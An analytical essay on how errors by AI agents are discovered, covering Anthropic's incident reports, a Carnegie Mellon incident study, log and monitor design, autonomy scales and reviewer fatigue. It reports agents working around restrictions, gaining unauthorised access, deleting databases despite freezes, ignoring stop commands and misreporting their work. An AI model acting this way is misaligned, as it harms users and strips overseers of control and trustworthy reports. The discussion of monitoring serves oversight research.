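Outsiders can provide good feedback when they know where a message came from. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Mellon study of 695 published incidents, describes an Amazon Alexa device that recorded a couple's private conversation and sent it to one of the husband's employees. The couple learned of this from the employee. In another case, an agent testing what it could do with a gym's booking system removed another member from a waiting list. When asked to undo this, it reported that it could not restore the person's place. The member had no connection with the agent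 or its user, and would probably have blamed the gym.

The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* (2026) reports the company's assessment that the incidents had "minimal real-world impact" and were less severe than some earlier ones. That seems a fair description of what happened to this tip, but the website's spam label kept it from investigators, and a more convincing tip might have reached them. The case resembles a near miss on the road, except that a written record remained in the website's files for anyone who knew to look.

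### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts the incidents into four categories. One is submitting a sensitive form on a real website, and the other three involve Claude models working around restrictions.

The company has turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations, as *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) also reports. It intends to keep access off until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It has also stopped some public evaluations or moved them offline, and it is moving internal agents to centrally managed computers with stronger containment. Fortune adds that the company is changing how it trains its models.

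Cutting the connection is probably the most dependable of these measures, because it also stops errors nobody has thought of. But the connection has to really be cut. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four earlier incidents in which a misconfiguration connected supposedly offline tests to the internet. The measure also doesn't help with agents in ordinary use, many of which need to send messages and fill in forms.

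In Anthropic's own tests, software it built blocked every case in its October report. Like the tests of Wu's automatic reader on past fabrications, this is weak evidence that a tool will catch new kinds of error. According to Bot Mutiny, Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, welcomed the disclosure but told TechCrunch that it underlined the need for independent verification.

### What a log has to contain

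Someone reading the agent's logs could have found the tip without help from the police. The logs would have needed to include the exact text submitted, the address it went to, the website's response, the time, and the instructions the agent was following. An entry that recorded only "form submitted, success" would not have been enough. A system outside the agent's control should keep this record.

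The log also has to record whether the agent was connected to the outside world, which its operators may not know. An incident at OpenAI prompted Anthropic to search its records in July for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems (Willison, 2026). Anthropic counted three incidents, involving six runs, among 141,006 evaluation runs (quoted in Willison, 2026).

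The company had relied on an AI agent's search to finish quickly, but the search missed a set of transcripts from other runs with internet access. Staff found these in August while gathering transcripts to share with the research group METR. They contained a fourth incident, from January, that had gone unnoticed for about seven months. If the network itself had logged every connection, the company would have had a more reliable list of runs to search.

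### Automated and sampled reading

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, picked out 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, and Claude then reviewed those. A person spending two minutes on each would need about 150 working years.

A two-stage search finds an error only if both stages work:

share of errors found = share that the first stage passes on × share of those that the second stage recognises

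If each share were 90%, the search would find 81% of the errors. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. Finding the known ones is only partly reassuring, because the company already knew what they looked like. The result is also weak evidence about lesser errors, and the police tip became known 19 days after Anthropic published the result.

The first stage would do little to find a false tip in a test like the one in July. Every run is supposed to visit real webpages, so web addresses appear in both good and bad runs. The second stage would have to look specifically for false statements to outsiders.

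Reading a random sample of runs, like a small canary release, works well for common errors but can easily miss rare ones. With six bad runs among 141,006, a random sample of 1,000 would have about a 4% chance of including any of them. A 95% chance would require reading about 55,000.

Choosing runs by what the agent did makes more sense. A reviewer could read every run in which the agent submitted a form, sent a message or spent money, and a random sample of the rest. This rule would have selected the July run even if its result looked unremarkable. There may still be too many such runs for people to read, in which case a model has to read them first and pass the doubtful ones to a person.

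### How often someone reads the log

A log gives a supervisor no feedback until someone reads it. If errors arise evenly over time and each review covers all the old entries, with a chance c of recognising any given error, then:

average discovery latency = time between reviews × (1 ÷ c − ½)

A daily review that recognises half of the errors finds them after 1.5 days on average. A review every 90 days that recognises 95% takes about 50 days. Frequent, mediocre reviews therefore find errors sooner than occasional careful ones, provided that the misses are random. If the reader isn't looking for a certain kind of error, errors of that kind can stay hidden indefinitely. Many reviews also cover only new entries, so an error that one of them misses stays hidden until someone rereads the old entries, as Anthropic did with the January incident.

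Some checks act before an error has an effect. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects attempts to escape a test environment and unexpected internet access, then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. An agent submitting an ordinary form on a page it was supposed to visit might not trigger the classifier. The paper also reports that automated monitors read transcripts of past evaluations and found several misconfigured test environments that had not led to any harm outside them.

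### What people could see, stop and undo

The Carnegie Mellon researchers drew their incidents from two public databases, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database. They checked 950 candidates against the original news reports and kept the 695 in which something went wrong between a deployed agent and the people who used or encountered it. Their broad definition of an agent includes chatbots and voice assistants.

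In 453 incidents (65%), a person was involved in each contribution the agent made, which the study calls low autonomy. In the other 242, the agent took the lead while the person delegated the task, approved proposals or looked at what it had done. The researchers sorted the problems into 12 types, and one incident could involve several. These six concern what people could see, stop or undo:

| Problem | Low autonomy | High autonomy | Example at high autonomy |
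|---|---|---|---|
| The user can't see what the agent is doing | 19 | 19 | An agent tidying a desktop removed a folder with about 15 years of family photos |
| Nobody notices an error before it spreads | 114 | 38 | A coding agent reversed a login check, and over 170 apps went into use with the flaw |
| The user can't easily limit or pause the agent | 45 | 36 | An agent deleted a company's database despite an explicit freeze on changes |
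| The error is visible, but too late to stop | 6 | 54 | An agent deleted a database and its backups in about nine seconds |
| An attempt to stop the agent fails | 25 | 17 | An agent went on deleting emails after repeated commands to stop |
| Nobody can repair the damage | 22 | 20 | An agent clearing one project's cache deleted an entire drive partition |

At high autonomy, the most common of these problems was that people saw the error too late to stop it. Reading the logs would not have saved the database that disappeared in nine seconds. In another case, someone persuaded a financial firm's agent to export 45,000 customer records, and the system logged the export only after the data had left. Logs can help explain such errors, but preventing them requires a limit on what the agent can do or an approval step before it acts.

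Wang and colleagues argue that what people can see, stop and undo depends on the agent's setup as well as the model. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. If Operator had been able to report prices only, it would have returned a list. Similarly, if Anthropic's test had let the model fill in forms but not submit them, the police tip would have remained a draft.

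The argument is convincing for these cases, but it relies on comparing different incidents. The researchers recommend testing it by changing only the set-up while keeping the model and task the same. They also warn that approval steps can fail, because an agent may skip them or people may approve everything without looking.

### Why the counts do not measure prevalence

The table cannot show how often agents fail in each way. Wang and colleagues caution that public databases may over-represent severe outcomes, consumer products and events covered by English-language journalists. Failures that a company catches internally, or that nobody notices, rarely appear in these databases. A deleted database is hard to overlook and makes a good news story. The police were unaware of the false tip, so it probably became public only because Anthropic disclosed it.

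The incidents date from 2016 to 2026, and most of those at high autonomy are recent, so some of the differences between the low-autonomy and high-autonomy groups may reflect newer products rather than greater autonomy. The high-autonomy group also combines users who approved a plan in advance with users who saw only a summary afterwards.

The study also missed some relevant incidents in the databases. The researchers checked 280 of the 2,775 records that their search passed over and found 23 that belonged in the study, which suggests the search missed about 230 in all. None of the 23 needed a new category, so the list of problems is probably more complete than the counts.

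### What incident reports should record

Neither database records how autonomously the agent worked, how many actions it took between the last human input and the harm, whether there was an approval step, whether anyone could undo the result, or who was harmed. With these facts, a reader could judge whether a different set-up would have given someone a chance to intervene.

Reports should also describe how the error was discovered. They could start with four dates: when the agent made the error, when it first had an effect, when someone recognised it, and when the people affected were told. They should say who or what found the error, and whether by chance or while looking for errors of that kind. They should also say whether anyone then searched other runs for the same mistake, because a single reported case may be the only one anyone happened to read.

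Bot Mutiny gives the minute the police tip was submitted and the day Anthropic discovered it, but not what led Anthropic to it. If Anthropic was deliberately searching for submitted forms, other companies could copy that method. If an employee came across the tip by chance in a transcript, similar errors could remain undiscovered in transcripts no one has read.

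## Autonomy scales for agents and what they do about late errors

An incident report could state how autonomously an agent was working if people agreed on a scale. Several writers have proposed one, often with SAE's driving levels in mind, but four of the proposals grade quite different things. A good test of each is an error that becomes visible a month after the agent makes it. In the earlier billing example, an agent changed one line and got the tax rounding wrong. Suppose an accountant notices 30 days later, while preparing a tax return, by which time 150,000 invoices are wrong.

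### What the four proposals grade

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role. An operator plans the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator divides the tasks with the agent, and a consultant comments on its plans and results. An approver hears from the agent only when it gets stuck or needs permission for something consequential. At the highest level, the user is an observer with an activity log and an emergency off-switch. Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose the level, so autonomy doesn't have to rise whenever models improve. Even a very capable agent can be required to ask before every action.

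*Defining AI-Native Systems* (Tan, 2026) grades an AI's authority to change a system, from adjusting settings to rewriting programs to redesigning the whole system. Tan assigns no autonomy to a trained model that selects which data to keep in fast memory, because it can't change its own rules, even though it may make thousands of decisions a second. Tan would let an AI rewrite programs on its own initiative only if a detector can detect when adjusting the settings no longer works, every revision passes verification, and a tested version without AI remains available as a fallback. People keep control of the system's purpose.

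Tan applies the same idea to cars. A robotaxi's software stays fixed while it drives. The company collects data from the fleet, then changes, tests and releases the software, and Tan locates the autonomy in this maintenance process. This view helps in thinking about late errors, because a fault that thousands of cars share is much easier to find in the fleet's records than during one ride.

*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026) presents the AAM/5C model, designed for the computer systems of large organisations. The model has five levels, from fully manual operation to "governed" autonomy. Goujon, an architect at IBM, explicitly adapts J3016 and makes rollback to a stable state the counterpart of a car's minimal risk condition. An agent may act on its own only if someone can reverse the act within five minutes, by a method chosen beforehand. Irreversible acts go to a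 person. These are design targets, and Goujon reports no measurements.

*AI Code Is Self-Driving?*, a developer's personal essay from 2026, maps SAE's six levels onto programming almost one to one. At Level 2 a person reviews every line, at Level 3 they judge whether a finished feature works as intended, and at Level 4 the agent freely changes code within a part of the program. The developer recommends staying at Levels 2 to 3 for now.

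| Proposal | What increases with the level | Who might find the tax error within the month |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | How much the agent does without its user | A user who happens to check an invoice |
| Tan | How much of the system an AI may change | Whoever verifies the change, or a detector that measures the right thing |
| Goujon | How much the agents do without human approval | A monitoring agent, or a person in a periodic review |
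| *AI Code Is Self-Driving?* | How far the person steps back from the code | The reviewer, before the change goes in |

### An approver who never gets the call

An operator or collaborator works alongside the agent, so they have some chance of seeing a wrong invoice. An approver is much less likely to see one, because a wrong rounding rule doesn't stop the agent's work or give it a reason to contact them. Feng and colleagues let the approver list in advance which actions need permission, so a careful company could include any change to tax calculations. The approver would then see the faulty line on the first day, but would still have to recognise the fault.

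An observer could find the edit in the activity log. But the observer's only control at this level is the off-switch, so someone else would have to correct the invoices. Feng and colleagues say that the risks of such agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They also ask, without answering, how to keep approval from becoming "meaningless rubber stamping" and how an agent can tell which actions are consequential.

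Late errors could also distort the level that an agent receives. Feng and colleagues propose testing an agent first without help and then with increasing help from a user, until it succeeds often enough. Suppose the required success rate is 90%, and an agent passes 92 of 100 tasks on its own. If five of those 92 results contain errors that the tests miss, the agent's real success rate is 87%, but it would still qualify for the highest level. A third party would then issue a certificate stating the agent's maximum level, and the developer would have to renew it after changing the agent's tools or environment. It would make sense to review the certificate when late errors are found too, but Feng and colleagues don't mention this.

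People may also find the roles hard to apply. When Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) piloted them in a survey of developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*, participants found them difficult and slow to interpret, so the researchers switched to a plain five-point scale.

### What has to trigger a fallback

Tan's fallback works best for the kind of program the paper mostly discusses. If an AI writes a poor rule for choosing which data to keep in fast memory, requests slow down, a monitor detects the slowdown, and the system returns to the old rule. The bad rule wastes some time but has no lasting effect.

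Tan promises that the system will never do worse than its fallback, provided that the switch is reversible and there is "no cross-version state corruption", meaning that the new version must not leave damaged data for the old one. The billing program fails this second condition. Restoring the old line corrects future invoices, but 150,000 wrong ones remain in the records and with customers.

Tan's detector triggers the switch when it finds signs that conditions have changed and that the current program can no longer perform well enough, however well the AI adjusts its settings. This addresses a real kind of silent error, since a system that can only adjust settings cannot detect that it needs a different program. The tax error is of another kind, because the workload hasn't changed and the program runs as fast as before. To detect it, the company would have to compare the tax totals with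 an independent calculation. Tan lists detection first among the open problems and considers it harder than the task it protects.

Verification before release is more likely to stop the faulty line, if someone has written a test for the rounding rule. Tan also wants each revision to come with a record of the changed code, the test results, the reason for the change and the retained fallback. An investigator could use these records a month later to find the cause quickly, but the records would not reveal that anything was wrong.

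In Goujon's model, the five-minute target covers the time from detection to the return to the earlier state. An error that goes unnoticed for 30 days and takes four minutes to reverse therefore meets the target. Goujon limits the time to respond but not the discovery latency in the inequality from the start of this comparison with driving.

Goujon assigns people and programs to look for errors. One agent watches for side effects after each sensitive action, and a human "Policy Auditor" checks every quarter whether the controls have become a formality. Goujon considers it a warning sign if the software that approves actions has never refused one. This is a sensible rule, but a quarterly review could easily come after the accountant's discovery.

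The model's financial case also leaves out delay. Goujon assumes that 3% of autonomous acts are wrong and that each wrong act costs twice as much as the human work it replaced. With these figures, an agent system saves 2.78 times what it costs to run, against a target of 2.5. If the other figures stay the same, the ratio falls below the target once an average error costs about 4.5 times the human work. Wrong invoices that go unnoticed for a month could easily cost more than that.

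### The state that a rollback restores

A stopped car is not always safe, because it may be in a lane of fast traffic. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) cites a classification by Stolte and colleagues in which a minimal risk condition "may exceed the accepted risk threshold" for a safe state. *Automated vehicles* (2026) also notes that a car that has completed a minimal risk manoeuvre may not be in an acceptable state.

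An old version of a program may not be safe either. The agent in the earlier illustration, which makes 40 changes a day, leaves about 17 undiscovered defects in the code at any time. If each has a constant daily chance of discovery, averaging 21 days, people have found and fixed about 13 of the 17 that were there 30 days ago:

16.8 × (1 − e^(−30 ÷ 21)) ≈ 12.8

Restoring the whole program to its state 30 days ago would bring those 13 defects back and discard 1,200 later changes, 98% of them good. A rollback minutes after a mistake has neither problem, so the comparison with stopping a car works much better for errors that people notice at once.

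### How errors become part of a program

Programmers can instead reverse only the faulty change, but this gets harder as other code comes to rely on it. *AI Code Is Self-Driving?* makes this its main argument. A driving error that causes no accident usually has no effect on the next trip, but a bad design decision stays in the program, and programmers build new features on it and write tests around it. For example, an agent changes how a shared function works. The next week another change adds to it, and a month later a third connects it to a previously independent part of the program. Each change looks reasonable when someone reviews it alone.

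A faulty change can quickly become hard to remove without affecting other work, because later changes may depend on it. If each later change has a 0.1% chance of depending on the faulty one, and the agent makes 40 changes a day, the chance that none of them depends on it is 96% after one day (0.999^40) and 30% after 30 days (0.999^1,200). The 0.1% is invented, and code would come to depend on a widely used function much faster than on a rarely used report.

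The contrast with driving is somewhat unfair, though. A single drift across a lane is comparable to one wrong invoice, and a fault in the car's software is comparable to the faulty line of code that produced the invoice. Driving software accumulates faults too, as Waymo's recalls suggest. The contrast still matters to a supervisor, because a driver supervises the car's movements while a programmer reviews changes to the software itself.

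The essay presents no data, and its statement that complexity in code "only grows" is too strong, since programmers routinely delete and rewrite code. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 6,000 sessions in which only 44% of the code that agents wrote survived into the final commits. The developer's argument is still persuasive about errors that nobody recognises as errors, since people have no reason to remove them. But it also applies to human programmers. Maintainers reviewed changes to the Linux kernel long before agents wrote any, yet some of its bugs lasted for 20 years.

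### What closer review can catch

Levels 2 and 3 protect a program only if the reviewer can see the error. To catch the tax error, a Level 2 reviewer would have to know the rounding rule and notice that one line breaks it. A Level 3 reviewer would look at the finished feature, where the invoices appear normal.

*Hedwig* (2026) reports a survey of 21 experienced users, in which the most common worry was subtle bugs that pass review (13 people). Twelve worried about losing their own understanding of the code, which would make such bugs harder to spot. Yet 11 preferred the agent to check in only at important milestones.

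Conversation logs show how people respond to the errors they notice. Tang and colleagues used an AI model to analyse 20,574 sessions with coding agents and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something. The logs showed a resolution in only 9.3% of the episodes, and in 91.5% of the resolved episodes the developer had to correct the agent explicitly. In 22.6% of all episodes the agent had misreported its own work, for example by announcing success too early. The overall rate of problems fell, but misreports made up a growing share of them. The study counts only errors that developers objected to in the conversation, so it doesn't measure how many went unnoticed.

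Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Of the developers who said they checked all or most of the AI's code with care, 61% nevertheless often let the agent take some kind of action, such as running a command, without looking closely at the request. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems did this more often than the others, perhaps because heavy users hear of more problems and face more approval requests. The participants came from social media, referrals and a paid survey site, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general.

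The agent's maker has even more striking figures. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests for permission to act but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents. Most commands are harmless, so the 97% alone doesn't prove carelessness. To test this, a research firm gave 1,053 paid testers coding work and replaced one permission request per session with a clearly dangerous command:

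| Who or what checked the command | Dangerous commands blocked |
|---|---|
| Testers, overall | 143 of 1,053 (13.6%) |
| Testers, early in a session | About 17% |
| Testers, after 50 or more requests | About 5% |
| Anthropic's automatic classifier | 937 of 1,053 (89%) |

The testers blocked only six commands that the classifier allowed, so using both would have blocked 943 (89.6%), hardly more than the classifier alone.

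Anthropic published these results to justify replacing manual approval with the classifier. The testers were also working on code that wasn't theirs, so they had less to lose than a developer would. But low stakes alone don't easily explain the decline during a session, since the stakes were low from the start. The classifier targets actions that are destructive, irreversible, or reach outside the user's own environment, so it would not be expected to block an ordinary edit to a line that rounds tax.

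Usage data suggest that people also grant agents more freedom over time. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an earlier Anthropic study in which new users let the agent act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so more often. Wu and colleagues report from the same records that experienced users also interrupt the agent more. They may have learned to stop checking each step and instead intervene when something looks wrong. This can work well for visible mistakes but gives little protection against silent ones.

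### Learning from feedback that comes late

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein asked when an expert's intuition deserves trust. Klein had studied firefighters with excellent judgement, and Kahneman had studied experts whose confident forecasts were often wrong. They agreed that intuition deserves trust only when the situation contains reliable clues to what will happen and the person has had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn those clues. Feeling confident is not a sign that either condition holds.

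Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) uses driving as an example of good conditions for learning from experience. Drivers learn to brake for bends because they feel at once whether they braked too hard or too little. Harbour pilots find it harder to learn because the large ships they steer respond slowly. Someone who supervises an agent may wait weeks for a result, and the eventual bug report seldom includes who approved the change or what they overlooked. The agent's maker may also have replaced the model by then, so clues learned from the old one may no longer be reliable.

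The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls learning environments "kind" when feedback is prompt and accurate and "wicked" when it is missing, late or misleading. *Educating Intuition* (2001) describes an early twentieth-century doctor who predicted typhoid by feeling patients' tongues. His predictions kept coming true because his unwashed hands spread the disease. A supervisor can get similarly misleading confirmation when an agent writes both the code and the tests. The tests pass, so the approval seems justified, and the supervisor becomes more confident without learning anything about the code.

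Late feedback causes trouble even when people know roughly how a system works. Berndt Brehmer's *Dynamic Decision Making* (1992) describes experiments in which participants directed firefighting units in a simulated forest. They did much worse when the units' reports arrived late, and generally failed to adapt to the delay. One way to adapt would have been to let the units act on what they could see. For agents, the equivalent is an automatic check on each piece of work, such as a test of the tax total on every invoice.

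*The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) describes how developers turn what they learn into lasting written guidance for their agents. The guidance can preserve a lesson after people have forgotten it. But developers repeat the cycle of review and correction only until they are satisfied with the result, so they have to find out some other way about an error that appears a month later.

### Why silence can look like success

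A supervisor who judges an agent by the problems reported so far will underestimate its error rate, especially at first. The share of defects found so far follows the same formula as the share of failures that a study finds by its end, so the apparent defect rate starts near zero and only slowly approaches the true one. For the agent with 40 changes a day and a true defect rate of 2%, this gives:

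| Days of work | Changes | Defects made | Defects found | Apparent rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 280 | 5.6 | 0.8 | 0.3% |
| 21 | 840 | 16.8 | 6.2 | 0.7% |
| 90 | 3,600 | 72 | 55 | 1.5% |

After a week, the agent appears almost seven times as reliable as it is, and this is when a supervisor is likely to decide how much of its work to check. If the supervisor then reads less, the agent's record can improve simply because fewer of its errors are found. Suppose 1,000 changes contain 20 defects and a reviewer recognises half of the defects in the changes they read. A reviewer who reads every change finds ten defects, while one who reads a fifth of the changes finds two. The second reviewer may conclude that the agent makes few mistakes and read even less.

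The surveys and experiments fit this explanation, but none of them measured people's trust before and after a late error was discovered. The falling block rate in Anthropic's test could be due to fatigue alone, and experienced users may give the agent more freedom because they have learned which tasks suit it.

A company can avoid the arithmetical part of the mistake by judging the agent only on older work. If defects take an average of 21 days to find, about 95% of them are found within 63 days, so changes made nine weeks ago give a fairly accurate defect rate. But the company may no longer use the model that made those changes, and the rate still omits defects that nobody ever finds.
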